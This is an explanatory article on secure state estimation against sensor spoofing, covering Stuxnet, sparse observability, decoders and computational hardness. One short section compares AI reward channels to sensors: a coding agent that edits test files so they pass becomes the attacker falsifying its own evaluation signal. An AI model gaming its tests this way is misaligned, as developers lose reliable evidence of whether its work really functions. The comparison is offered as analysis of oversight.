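# Secure State Estimation under Sensor Spoofing, and What It Implies for AI Reward and Specification Channels

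## What is secure state estimation, and what is the attacker assumed to control?

Secure state estimation is the part of control theory that studies when one can recover the true state of a physical system even though an adversary falsifies some of its sensors. The best-known case of such an attack is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the control room, so the operators saw normal readings while the malware closed valves and let the gas pressure climb. How much damage it did is still unclear.

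### A car and its equations

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. One example is a car on a straight road with its cruise control on. The car's *state* is its position and velocity. Anyone who knows the state and how hard the engine and brakes will push from now on can work out where the car will be at any later moment. That push is the *input*. *Sensors* measure parts of the state, and the *controller*, here the cruise-control computer, uses the readings to choose the next input. To choose well, it needs an estimate of the state, which a program computes using only the readings and a model of the car.

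The standard model is linear and moves in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, a list of n numbers, and u(t) is the input. The matrix A carries the state forward by one step, and B describes how the input affects it. The vector y(t) contains the p sensor readings, and each row of C gives the mixture of state variables that one sensor measures. The last term, e(t), is the *attack vector*. It contains the false amount added to each reading, which is zero for every sensor the attacker has not tampered with.

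With one-second steps, the rows of A for the car are (1, 1) and (0, 1), because the new position is the old position plus the velocity, and the velocity carries over. The car has three sensors: a GPS receiver, a receiver that gets the car's position from roadside beacons, and a wheel-speed sensor. The rows of C are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with n = 2 and p = 3.

The estimator knows the input, so it can subtract the input's effect from the readings. It also knows A, so if it finds the starting state x(0), it can run the model forward to get the present state. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) therefore omits the input and studies how to recover x(0) from the readings y(t) = CAᵗx(0) + e(t) over T steps.

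With no attacker, if the car coasts at 10 metres per second from position 0, a GPS receiver read once a second gives 0, 10, 20. The first reading is the position and the difference between the first two is the velocity, so two readings determine the state. The wheel-speed sensor gives 10, 10, 10 wherever the car started, so no number of its readings alone can determine the position. A plant with a given set of sensors is *observable* when the readings over time determine the state uniquely, so the car is observable through GPS but not through wheel speed.

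The general test is whether the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. If it does, only the zero state produces readings that are all zero. For GPS the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2. For wheel speed both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is 1. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) note in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that n steps are enough. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones, so later readings add no new equations.

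### What the attacker may do

Over T steps the estimator receives pT readings, which give pT equations. With e(t) included, if every sensor may carry any false amount at every step, there are n + pT unknowns. For the car over 100 seconds, that makes 300 equations in 302 unknowns, and a fourth sensor makes it 400 in 402. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither more sensors nor more time closes this gap, because each new reading can add its own unknown.

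So we have to limit the attacker, usually by assuming that at most s of the p sensors carry false data. With s = 1, each guess about which of the car's sensors is false leaves 300 equations in 102 unknowns, and for many wrong guesses those equations have no solution.

Ballotta and colleagues also give a practical reason for assuming a limit on the number of compromised sensors: large plants spread their sensors over a wide area, and attackers have limited resources. This reason seems weaker when all the sensors share one network, because someone who gets onto that network may reach every sensor. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) includes that case in its analysis. If the attacker does reach every sensor, s equals p and the limit gives no protection.

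The attacker can add any values to the readings of the s sensors it controls. Shoukry and Tabuada assume no bound on the size of these values, no statistical pattern and no rule for how they change over time. Fawzi and colleagues mention that one could cap the attacker's energy or use prior knowledge of the state (for example, that a quantity cannot be negative), but they do neither.

Even if the attacker can add only a constant error to each sensor, we still need a limit on how many sensors it can corrupt. Ballotta and colleagues review this case. The number of unknowns then stops growing with time, and the car example has five unknowns and 300 equations. But recovering the state still fails for any plant whose matrix A has the eigenvalue 1, which includes the car and a standard test model of a power grid. If the car were 500 metres further back and the attacker added 500 metres to both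 position sensors, every reading would be the same.

The attacker is assumed to know everything, including the matrices, the estimator's program and the threshold that triggers an alarm. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) concede that real attackers often know less, but defend the assumption as a worst-case benchmark. The assumption doesn't make the noise-free problem harder, because the guarantee there already covers every attack, including the one a perfectly informed attacker would pick. Fawzi and colleagues count s errors as correctable only if a single *decoder*, a rule that computes the state from readings of which some may be false, returns the right x(0) for every starting state and every attack on any s sensors.

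The estimator does not know which sensors are false. If it did, it could discard them and the problem would be ordinary estimation. Suppose the GPS receiver gives 500, 510, 520, the beacon receiver gives 0, 10, 20, and the wheel-speed sensor gives 10 throughout. Either the car started at 0 and the GPS is false, or it started at 500 and the beacon receiver is false. Each explanation requires only one false sensor, and the wheel speed fits both. Whether other sensors could show which explanation is right depends on the plant, but no decoder can guarantee the right answer once half or more of the sensors are false.

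The model assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same while the estimator works. Fawzi and colleagues argue that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the time the estimator needs, and that an attacker who switched sensors at every step would give up access they already had. The attacker need not use every captured sensor all the time. In an example from Shoukry and Tabuada with four sensors and four time steps, the second sensor is off by 2, 5, 6 and 10 and the third by 4, 8, 0 and 12; the zero is a step at which the attacker left that sensor alone. If the attacker picks up a new sensor halfway through, one can count it as attacked from the beginning, and the model still holds as long as the total number of attacked sensors stays within s.

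The remaining assumptions protect the defender's side. The estimator has the correct A and C, and it runs as its designers wrote it. In the basic version the attacker also leaves the actuators alone, the devices such as valves and brakes that carry out the input. (Someone who holds both actuators and sensors can mount a *covert attack*, changing the plant through its inputs and subtracting the effect from the readings.)

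The standard model covers an attacker who controls some of the sensors, or the wires from some of them (the equations are the same for both). Stuxnet fits this model poorly, although both Fawzi and colleagues and Shoukry and Tabuada cite it as a reason for their work. In Langner's account, the malware ran on the industrial controller itself, and the signals between the instruments and the legitimate control program passed through the malware's code. Even if that program had included a rule for weighing one sensor against another, it would have been weighing replayed data.

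### Why faults and noise are a different problem

Engineers used fault detection to find bad sensors long before they worried about attackers. A monitor compares each reading with the value that a model of the plant predicts, and the difference is called the *residual*. A broken sensor sticks or drifts independently of the other sensors, but an attacker can choose false values that agree with one another and with the model.

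Another problem is that classical designs use one residual signal per way of failing, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that there are too many ways of failing here for that to work. With 20 sensors of which any 5 may be false, there are 15,504 possible sets of false sensors. Robust control designs for disturbances within a known bound, and stochastic estimation for disturbances with a known probability distribution, but an attacker has no reason to stay within the bound or follow the distribution.

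The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy sensors, predicts the state from the model at each step and then corrects the prediction by a multiple of the residual. This is the right correction for Gaussian noise, but it leaves the filter vulnerable to spoofing. Once the filter has settled, the multiple is constant, so adding a false amount a thousand times larger to a sensor reading moves the estimate a thousand times further.

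The same problem arises without a filter in a plant with a single state variable. In an example from *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), one number drifts at random and three sensors each measure it directly, with small random errors. Averaging the three readings reduces the noise, but if an attacker adds 300 to one of them, the average moves by 100. The median stays between the two clean readings whatever the attacker does to the third.

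An alarm on large residuals would catch an attack that crude, but it does not protect the filter in general. Jovanov and Pajic show that for a large class of plants, an attacker who controls a suitable set of sensors can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth while barely raising the chance of an alarm. The robust Kalman filter, a variant, discounts outliers, but in 2013 Shoukry and Tabuada knew of no guarantee for it against a deliberate attacker.

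Real sensors are noisy as well as open to attack. Without noise, the decoder can recover the state exactly if the plant passes a stronger version of the observability test, but noise limits any guarantee to a bound on the error.

### What authentication covers

Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A sensor can share a secret key with the estimator and attach to each reading a *message authentication code*, a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. This protects against tampering on the network, because an attacker who alters a reading in transit cannot produce the matching tag. Even Jovanov and Pajic's attacker, who is otherwise all-knowing, does not know the key.

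Authenticating messages adds data and delay, which matter more in a control loop than in e-mail. Packets on the basic version of the network inside cars carry only 64 bits of data, so authentication tags either do not fit or need packets of their own. Jovanov and Pajic describe two sensors on a shared network whose messages fit the schedule without tags but not when every message carries one. Anand and colleagues add that the delay from cryptographic processing can itself make a controlled plant unstable.

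Authenticating only some sensor messages can greatly limit a spoofing attacker. In Jovanov and Pajic's analysis, even if messages are authenticated only intermittently and the attacker knows when, either the estimation error stays bounded or the attack can be detected. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10 per cent of messages kept control performance acceptable. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) reaches a similar result for an estimator designed to withstand false sensor data. Occasionally authenticating data from some of the sensors rules out unbounded errors from stealthy attacks.

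All of this secures the path from the sensor to the estimator. The tag proves that the reading is the one the sensor produced, but not that the sensor measured an unaltered signal. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) addresses attacks on the magnetic field, light or radio wave that the sensor measures. If someone alters that signal before the sensor digitises it, no digital protection afterwards can restore it.

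One example is the wheel-speed sensor of an anti-lock braking system. In a simulation, a driver braking on ice keeps control until an attacker makes the right rear sensor register too low a speed, and the car skids off the road. If the attacker does this with a magnetic signal from outside the sensor, the sensor still works properly and its key stays secret, so it would attach a valid authentication tag to every false reading.

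The only remaining check is to compare the reading with other evidence about the same plant. If the GPS position changes at a different rate from the odometer distance, at least one of the two is wrong. The comparison does not show which, so solving the problem depends on how many sensors there are and how many an attacker controls.

### The same question about an AI agent

Developers observe an AI agent in training or under evaluation through something like sensors. The *reward channel* is the path by which they measure and deliver its training or evaluation signal, such as automated tests, a score from another model, or a human rating. The *observation trace* is the record over time of what the sensors reported, as distinct from what happened. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever a set of tests passes. Whether the program really works corresponds to the state, the pass marks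 are the readings, and if the agent can edit the test files, its edits are the attack vector. Like the operators at Natanz, the developers have a trace and must work out what produced it. Theorists who study the agent's side of this problem use the term *corrupt reward MDP* for a decision problem in which the observed reward may differ from the true reward in some states. Two of the standard assumptions seem doubtful here. The agent also chooses the inputs, so the attacker and the controller are the same party, which the basic model rules out. And nobody can write down A and C for "the program does what the user wanted" as one can for a coasting car, so a decoder has much less to test a suspicious reading against.

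## How many corrupted sensors can be tolerated?

A simple example is a plant with one state variable that never changes, such as the water level in a sealed tank, and three identical sensors that each measure it directly. If the sensors read 5, 5 and 9 and at most one is false, the level must be 5, because a level of 9 would require two false sensors. With noise-free readings, a majority vote therefore gives the exact state whatever an attacker does to one sensor, as Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation*.

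Now suppose the readings are 5, 9 and 9. If at most one sensor is corrupted (s = 1), the level is 9 and the first sensor is false. But if the attacker holds two sensors and has set both to 9, the true level is 5 and the vote returns the wrong answer. The readings are the same in both cases, so no rule could be right in both. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but finding the level requires assuming s = 1, which the readings cannot confirm. They can sometimes refute it. For example, readings of 5, 7 and 9 mean that at least two sensors are false. An attacker who holds all three sensors can set them all to 9 without being detected.

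### Why the plant has to survive the loss of 2s sensors

Voting works for the tank because each sensor alone determines the state. The car's sensors measure different things, so there are no like votes to count, and the useful question is how many sensors the plant can lose and still be observable. Shoukry and Tabuada call a plant *k-sparse observable* if it stays observable after the removal of any k sensors. The central theorem, which Fawzi and colleagues proved in an equivalent form, is this:

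A decoder can recover the state against every attack on any s sensors if and only if the plant is 2s-sparse observable.

The number is 2s rather than s because the estimator does not know which sensors to discard. It has to choose between explanations that may each involve a different set of s corrupted sensors.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that the plant is 2s-sparse observable and that two starting states, x and x′, both explain the readings, each with at most s false sensors. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2s sensors as false. Every other sensor is correct under both, so the plant would produce the same readings on it from x as from x′. At least p − 2s such sensors remain, and the plant is observable through them, so x and x′ are the same state. A decoder can find this state by trying every set of s sensors as the false ones, though the computation required grows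 quickly with the number of sensors.

For the other half, suppose that the plant is not 2s-sparse observable. Then there is a group of 2s sensors without which the readings no longer determine the state. Because the model is linear, some nonzero starting state z gives a reading of zero at every step on every sensor outside the group. Split the group into G and H, with s sensors each. Let the sensors in G show what they would show if the plant had started at z, and let all the others show zero. One explanation is that the plant started at z and the attacker forced the sensors in H to zero. Another is that the plant started at zero and the attacker made the sensors in G show the readings for z. Each explanation requires only s corrupted sensors, and both give the same readings at every step, so any state a decoder returns is wrong in one of the two cases.

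The plant must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed, where s is the number of corrupted sensors. At least one sensor must therefore be left, so s must be less than half the total number of sensors, p/2. Three or four sensors can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor, and five or six can tolerate at most two. Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of correctable errors stops growing after n time steps, because later readings add no new equations.

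### Noticing an attack takes half as much redundancy

An attack is *undetectable* if the readings could have come from the plant running normally from some starting state. Suppose the true starting state is x, the attacker holds s sensors, and the falsified readings look like a normal run from x′. The p − s sensors the attacker does not hold then give the same readings from x as from x′. If the plant is s-sparse observable, x and x′ must be equal, and the attacker has changed nothing. So s-sparse observability is enough to detect any attack on s sensors. It is also necessary, because without it some non-zero state z affects at most s sensors, and an attacker who holds those can add the readings of z to them, so that the plant appears to have started from x + z.

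Detecting an attack on s sensors requires that the plant's state remain observable after any s sensors are removed, and correcting the attack requires the same for any 2s. Correction requires more because the estimator has to rule out every other attack on s sensors, whereas for detection it only has to rule out that there is no attack. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) state in *On Redundant Observability* that a plant allows the correction of s false sensors exactly when it allows the detection of 2s.

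The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to each message so that any two codewords differ in at least d places, where d is the code's minimum distance. Changing fewer than d symbols cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors. If fewer than d/2 symbols have changed, the received word is still closer to the original codeword than to any other, so the receiver can correct it.

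Mishra and colleagues carry this over by treating the starting state as the message and each sensor's readings over n steps as one symbol. The clean readings from all the sensors then form the codeword. The minimum distance d is the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between two different starting states, and a plant is k-sparse observable exactly when d is greater than k. Fawzi and colleagues note that when there is only one time step, the condition d > 2s is the textbook definition of a code over the real numbers that corrects s errors. The argument does not require linearity, and Mishra and colleagues extend it to any noise-free plant, provided sparse observability is defined in the same way.

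The tank has d = 3, so its sensors can detect two errors or correct one, but a single rule can't do both. A decoder that corrects one error returns 9 for the readings 5, 9 and 9, although both 9s may be false. The detection limit applies if a plant can be shut down whenever its sensors disagree. An aircraft that has to keep flying needs an estimate even when they disagree, so the lower correction limit applies.

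A plant may also tolerate fewer false sensors than the maximum possible for its number of sensors. Mishra and colleagues describe a plant with five sensors, any two of which determine the state while one alone does not. Its distance is 4, so it tolerates one false sensor, although some plants with five sensors can tolerate two. For example, let the state be two fixed numbers a and b, and let the sensors measure a, b, a + b, a − b and a + 2b. Suppose the readings are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 2. These could mean either that both numbers are 0 and the last two sensors are false, or that a is 0, b is 1, and the second and third sensors are false.

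### The car with two position sensors and a speed sensor

In the earlier car example, the GPS position was 500 metres ahead of the beacon position, and the wheel-speed readings were consistent with both. The theorem explains why nobody can tell which receiver is wrong. Removing both position receivers leaves only wheel speed, which does not determine position. The car is therefore not 2-sparse observable and cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor. It is 1-sparse observable, because removing any one sensor leaves at least one position receiver, so the estimator can still detect an attack on any single sensor, including a constant offset on one position receiver.

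Other attacks on the same car are correctable if at most one sensor is false. If the wheel-speed sensor reads 15 metres a second while both receivers show the car moving at 10, the wheel-speed sensor is false, because a true speed of 15 would require both receivers to be false. If the GPS position grows by 12 metres a second while the beacon position grows by 10 and the wheel-speed sensor also reads 10, the GPS is false. Only a constant offset in a position reading can't be corrected, and even then a decoder can recover the velocity, because any two explanations with one false sensor each differ only in position.

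Replacing the wheel-speed sensor with a third position receiver lets the car tolerate one false sensor. Any one receiver determines both position and velocity, so the car stays observable after losing any two sensors. Adding more wheel-speed sensors would not help. A car with two position receivers and ten wheel-speed sensors has a ceiling of five but a tolerance of zero, because removing the two receivers leaves it unobservable. To tolerate s attacks, this plant needs at least 2s + 1 position sensors, however many speed sensors it has.

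### A shortcut through the eigenvectors

Checking the theorem directly means checking every set of 2s sensors, which is 184,756 sets for 20 sensors and s = 5. For some plants, Fawzi and colleagues give a much shorter test that checks only the n *eigenvectors* of A. An eigenvector is a state v that one step of the plant only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Starting from v, the readings at time t are λᵗCv, so a sensor that reads zero at first always reads zero. If the eigenvalues all have different magnitudes, s errors are correctable if and only if Cv has more than 2s non-zero entries for every eigenvector v.

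This is because any other starting state is a mixture of eigenvectors. Over time, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in the mixture outgrows the rest, so every sensor that responds to it eventually responds to the mixture too. A mixture therefore affects at least as many sensors as the eigenvector that comes to dominate it.

The car fails the requirement because its matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice. So does any plant that oscillates, because complex eigenvalues come in pairs of equal magnitude. Lee and colleagues remove the requirement by showing that, for any A, the distance d (which they call the dynamic security index) equals the smallest number of non-zero entries in Cv over all eigenvectors v, including complex ones. Their proof takes a smallest set of sensors whose loss makes the plant unobservable, then uses a standard observability test to show that some eigenvector produces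 no output at the remaining sensors.

For the car, every eigenvector has the form (c, 0), a shift in position with no change in velocity. The two position receivers respond to it and the wheel-speed sensor does not, so d = 2. With three position receivers, d = 3. The shortcut helps less when A has many eigenvectors for the same eigenvalue. If nothing in the plant changes, every state is an eigenvector and has to be checked. Fawzi and colleagues think an efficient method for arbitrary plants is very unlikely.

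*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) reports that if the estimate only has to become correct in the long run, a weaker condition, *sparse detectability*, is necessary and sufficient. Parts of the state that die out by themselves no longer need sensors, so the test applies only to eigenvectors whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more. The weaker condition does not help the car, because its position error never dies out.

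### Why engineered plants often fall short of the ceiling

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that for almost all pairs of matrices A and C, the plant tolerates every s below p/2, the most any plant can tolerate. "Almost all" means that if the entries were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero, because exceptions occur only when certain polynomials in the entries equal zero. With random entries, the measurements from any single sensor over n steps determine the whole state.

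In one published example, n state variables move around a ring, one place per step, with one sensor at each place. For n = 5, this is like five suitcases on a circular conveyor with five scales. After five steps, each scale has weighed every suitcase, so any one scale is enough to recover all the weights, and the system tolerates two false scales. If the conveyor stops, the same five scales each weigh only one suitcase, and a single false scale goes unnoticed.

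The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because real plants are not random draws. The car's matrix A has a zero in its lower left corner because the car's position has no effect on its speed on a flat road. Any other number there, however small, would formally make the car observable through the wheel-speed sensor alone. But if that entry were one millionth, a 500-metre difference in position would change the speed by only half a millimetre per second after one step, far too little to distinguish from the noise of a real sensor.

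Lee and colleagues test their estimator on three rotating masses joined in a row by flexible shafts. Three sensors measure the angles of the masses, and two measure the differences between neighbouring angles. The ceiling for five sensors is two false ones, but this plant tolerates only one. If all three masses turn by the same extra angle, the three angle readings change and the two differences do not, so d = 3. Extra difference sensors would not raise d, because they would not respond to such a turn.

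The power grid model in Fawzi and colleagues' paper tolerates no false sensors, although it has 35 and the ceiling is therefore 17. The model has 5 generators and 10 state variables. Of its sensors, 34 measure power, either entering the grid at one of its 14 connection points or flowing along one of its lines, and the last measures the rotor angle of one generator. Power in this model depends on the differences between angles, so the power readings stay the same if every angle shifts by the same amount. The plant is therefore unobservable without the rotor-angle sensor, and an attacker who adds a constant to that one reading goes undetected. Fawzi and colleagues did not allow attacks on this sensor in their simulations. A real operator could get the same effect by protecting it well, or could install at least two more like it.

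In all these plants, some sensors measure only differences or rates of change, and adding more of them cannot reveal a shift that leaves every difference the same. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to security, and a designer should look for the change in the state that the fewest sensors respond to.

### Raising the tolerance with feedback

The physics of the plant largely fixes how a state turns into readings, so an engineer has less freedom than a code designer, who can choose the code. Feedback restores some of that freedom. If a controller sets the input to u = Kx, for a matrix K that the engineer chooses, the plant evolves according to A + BK instead of A. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a single input can steer the whole state, the engineer can choose K so that the plant reaches the ceiling on corrupted sensors. The engineer can still choose almost any eigenvalues,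 which govern how fast the plant settles, as long as they have distinct magnitudes and avoid a finite set of values.

In the car example, let the input be a push that changes the velocity directly, and let K = (−0.1, −0.7). The controller then pushes the car towards a target at position 0, harder the further away it is, and damps its velocity. The rows of A + BK are (1, 1) and (−0.1, 0.3), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.8. The bottom-left entry, which was 0 in A, is now −0.1, so position affects velocity.

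The new position is still the old position plus the velocity, so the eigenvector for an eigenvalue λ is (1, λ − 1). The wheel-speed sensor responds to it unless λ = 1, so the engineer only has to avoid that value. All three sensors then respond to both eigenvectors, so d rises from 2 to 3 and two position receivers plus a wheel-speed sensor can now tolerate one false sensor.

Suppose the car is standing at its target and the attacker adds 10 metres to the GPS reading. Before the feedback, the readings would also have fit a car standing 10 metres past its target with a false beacon receiver. With the feedback, a car that was really 10 metres past its target would be moving back at 1 metre per second after one step. The wheel-speed sensor still reads zero, so the GPS reading is false.

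Fawzi and colleagues assume that the controller applying K sits next to the plant and reads the true state over wires the attacker cannot reach. A separate supervisory system estimates the state from data sent over vulnerable links. If the attacker can falsify the sensors themselves, the controller also acts on false readings and the result does not apply. The feedback must also pull the car towards a definite position, which suits a vehicle following a timetable better than one on cruise control. The gain is mostly in speed, because a stable loop would eventually bring even a wrong estimate to the true state, while the decoder here finds that state exactly from two readings per sensor.

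### When the attacker also holds actuators

An attacker who controls the engine adds an unknown push at every step, so the estimator can no longer find later states by recovering the starting state and running the model forward. Fawzi and colleagues therefore require it to recover the whole sequence of states. They count attacked sensors and actuators together, and find that for almost all plants the maximum total is still the largest whole number below p/2.

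Showkatbakhsh and colleagues limit attacked actuators and attacked sensors separately, to at most r and s. Their condition uses *strong observability*, which means that the readings determine the starting state even when the inputs are unknown. The state is recoverable, possibly with a delay, if and only if the plant stays strongly observable after the removal of any 2s sensors, with the inputs of any 2r actuators unknown. As before, the numbers double because two explanations may each assume attacks on r actuators and s sensors, so they can differ on twice as many.

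Fewer than half the sensors can be under attack, but Showkatbakhsh and colleagues note that actuators have no such limit, and that in some plants the state can be recovered even if the attacker controls all of them. The car with three position receivers is one such plant. A push changes the car's velocity one step before it changes the position, so the difference between the first two positions gives the starting velocity, whatever the engine did in between. Even if the attacker controls the engine and one receiver, the estimator gets the right position and velocity, one step late.

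The car that gained its tolerance from feedback loses it if the attacker also controls the engine, because the wheel-speed reading could show which position sensor was false only if the engine obeyed the controller. Suppose the car is standing 10 metres from its target, while the attacker uses the engine to cancel the controller's push and makes the beacon receiver read 0. The GPS reads 10 and the wheel-speed sensor reads 0, just as they would if the car were at its target and only the GPS were false.

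## How is the true state computed, and at what cost?

If a plant is 2s-sparse observable, only one state can explain the readings when at most s sensors are false, but the estimator must still find that state. With 20 sensors, up to 5 of them false, there are 21,700 possible sets of false sensors, counting the empty set. Trying them all at a millisecond each would take about 22 seconds, but a car's controller needs a new estimate many times a second. With 60 sensors, up to 20 of them false, there are nearly eight quadrillion sets.

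### The exact decoder

Fawzi and colleagues define a decoder that returns the starting state requiring the fewest false sensors. For each candidate state x, it counts as false any sensor whose readings differ at any step from those the plant would have produced from x. For the tank with readings 5, 9 and 9, a level of 9 requires one false sensor, a level of 5 requires two and any other level requires three, so the decoder returns 9.

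No decoder can correct more false sensors than this one. Suppose the plant is 2s-sparse observable and at most s sensors are false. The true state then has a count of at most s, and so does the state the decoder returns, because the decoder picks the state with the lowest count. Two different states cannot both explain the readings with at most s false sensors, so the decoder has returned the true state.

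The decoder does not need to know s, so it returns an answer even when the attacker controls too many sensors, and gives no sign that the answer is wrong. Once x is known, subtracting the readings x would produce from the actual readings gives the attack vector, and so identifies the attacked sensors.

The search is slow because a sensor adds one to the count whether it is off by a millimetre or a kilometre. A small change in x therefore usually leaves the count the same and doesn't show which direction to move x next.

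### Which plants are hard and which are easy

Mao, Mitra and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) that finding the state that implies the fewest false sensors is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the plant.

The proof starts from an NP-hard problem, which is to find the solution of Fe = b with the fewest non-zero entries, given a matrix F and a vector b. It uses a plant whose state never changes, so A is the identity matrix, and chooses C so that the clean readings Cx are exactly the vectors that F sends to zero. The actual readings are any Y with FY = b. A vector e is then a possible attack vector, with Y = Cx + e for some state x, exactly when Fe = b. The attack on the fewest sensors is therefore the solution with the fewest non-zero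 entries, so a decoder that was fast for every plant would also solve the original problem fast.

Checking in advance how many false sensors a plant tolerates is also hard. Mao and colleagues show that deciding whether a plant is k-sparse observable is coNP-complete. Someone can prove that a plant lacks this property by naming k sensors and confirming with one rank calculation that the plant is unobservable without them. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every plant that has the property.

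These results concern the worst plants, and for many others a majority vote is enough. Mao and colleagues say that a sensor observes an eigenvalue λ if every eigenvector for λ produces a non-zero reading on that sensor. If at least 2s + 1 sensors observe each eigenvalue, one can recover the state in polynomial time.

1. Split the state into one part for each distinct eigenvalue. The parts evolve independently of one another.
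2. Split each sensor's readings in the same way. In an example with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3, the parts appear in four successive readings as multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4, 8) and (1, 3, 9, 27), so one can tell how much of each is present.
3. For each eigenvalue, compute that part of the state separately from each sensor that observes it.
4. Take the majority answer. At most s of the 2s + 1 answers are false, so at least s + 1 agree on the true one.

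The splitting takes on the order of pn³ arithmetic operations, which is about 300,000 for 20 sensors and 25 state variables.

The car with three position receivers passes this test for s = 1, because the only eigenvectors of its dynamics are shifts in position, and all three receivers respond to those. The estimator computes the car's position and velocity separately from each receiver's readings and takes the pair of values on which at least two receivers agree.

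If each eigenvalue has only one eigenvector up to scaling, as it does for the car, the eigenvalue test is equivalent to 2s-sparse observability. For such plants, computing the tolerance is easy, and so is recovering the state whenever recovery is possible.

The two tests can give different results when an eigenvalue has several independent eigenvectors. An example from the same paper amounts to two sealed tanks with three gauges on each. Removing any two gauges leaves at least one on each tank, so the plant tolerates one false gauge. But no single gauge observes the eigenvalue, because a change in one tank does not affect the gauges on the other.

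This plant's state is still easy to compute, since one can vote on each tank separately. In the harder cases, many quantities share an eigenvalue and many sensors measure different mixtures of them. Mao and colleagues conjecture that no fast method exists for plants that pass the 2s test but fail the eigenvalue test. Their NP-hardness proof does not settle the conjecture, because it includes cases in which the readings do not determine the state.

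Some parts of a plant's state can be easier to recover than others. Mao and colleagues describe a plant with four state variables and four sensors, one of which may be false. Only two sensors respond to the part with eigenvalue 3, so nobody can recover it reliably. A vote recovers the part with eigenvalue 2, and the part with eigenvalue 1 requires a search. Splitting the state into these parts makes the search smaller, and a sensor found to be false in one part can be ignored in the others.

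### Adding up the errors instead of counting sensors

Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster decoder, which adds up the sizes of the errors instead of counting the sensors that have them. Let Yᵢ be the list of T readings from sensor i, and let Oᵢx be the list the plant would produce on that sensor from the starting state x. The decoder chooses the x that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − Oᵢx‖ᵣ

where ‖·‖ᵣ is a measure of the size of a list, known as the ℓr norm. For r = 2 it is the square root of the sum of squares, and for r = ∞ it is the largest entry in absolute value. The sum over sensors makes this an ℓ1/ℓr decoder. It is a convex problem, which means that any point where no small step lowers the sum is a true minimum, and standard software solves it efficiently. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao had earlier made the same replacement for error-correcting codes over the real numbers.

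For three identical gauges read once, the sum is smallest at the median, so the readings 5, 9 and 9 again give 9.

The convex decoder corrects every attack on s sensors if and only if every set K of s sensors and every non-zero state z satisfy

Σ ‖Oᵢz‖ᵣ over the sensors in K < Σ ‖Oᵢz‖ᵣ over the sensors outside K

To see why, suppose the true state is x and the attacker makes the sensors in K show what they would show if the state were x + z. If the decoder picks x, the errors are all on the sensors in K. If it picks x + z, they are all on the other sensors. It picks x only if the errors on K add up to less than those on the other sensors. The exact decoder needs only that more than 2s sensors respond to z, however weakly, but this decoder also depends on how strongly they respond.

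A plant can therefore satisfy the exact condition and fail this one. Suppose the state is a single number x and the three sensors measure 10x, x and x. All three respond to any change, so the exact decoder can correct one false sensor. If x is 0 and the attacker sets the first sensor to 10, the readings are 10, 0 and 0. The exact decoder returns 0, which requires only one false sensor. The convex decoder returns 1, because the errors add up to 2, compared with 10 for the true state. Dividing the first sensor's readings by 10 would fix this example, but rescaling may not be enough in larger plants, where one sensor may respond strongly to some changes in the state and weakly to others.

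On the conveyor with five suitcases and five scales, the convex decoder can correct for two false scales, the most that any decoder can handle. Each scale weighs the same suitcases in a different order, so a given change in the weights produces errors of the same total size on every scale.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the method on a random plant with 25 state variables and 20 sensors. They chose the false sensors at random and made the false values about 20 times larger than the state. They ran 200 trials for each number of false sensors. The decoder always recovered the state within 15 time steps when fewer than six sensors were false; the ceiling for 20 sensors is nine. With more false sensors, recovery took more time steps on average.

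In the second test, on the power grid model with 35 sensors, the decoder succeeded in all 200 trials for each number of false sensors up to four, and in over 90 per cent of trials for up to twelve. The simulated attacker could not tamper with the rotor-angle sensor on which this grid depends, but the decoder was not told that this sensor was safe.

These trials show how the decoder performs on typical attacks. An attacker who knows the plant would instead look for a set of sensors K and a state z that violate the inequality above. If such sets are rare, 200 random trials are unlikely to include one, because with five of 20 sensors false they cover little more than one per cent of the possible sets.

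The same approach works when some actuators are under attack. The decoder then minimises the total size of the sensor errors plus λ times the total size of the false inputs, where the engineer chooses the weight λ. Fawzi and colleagues knew of no systematic way to choose it. They settled on λ = 10 by trial for a random plant and used λ = 0.001 for the grid. On the grid, the number of attacked generators made little difference to the success rate.

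### Searching with a logic solver

The convex decoder is faster, but loses the guarantee for some plants. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues keep the guarantee and try to shorten the search (*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, 2014). They use satisfiability modulo theories, a technique from software verification that combines a solver for true-or-false statements with a solver for numerical constraints.

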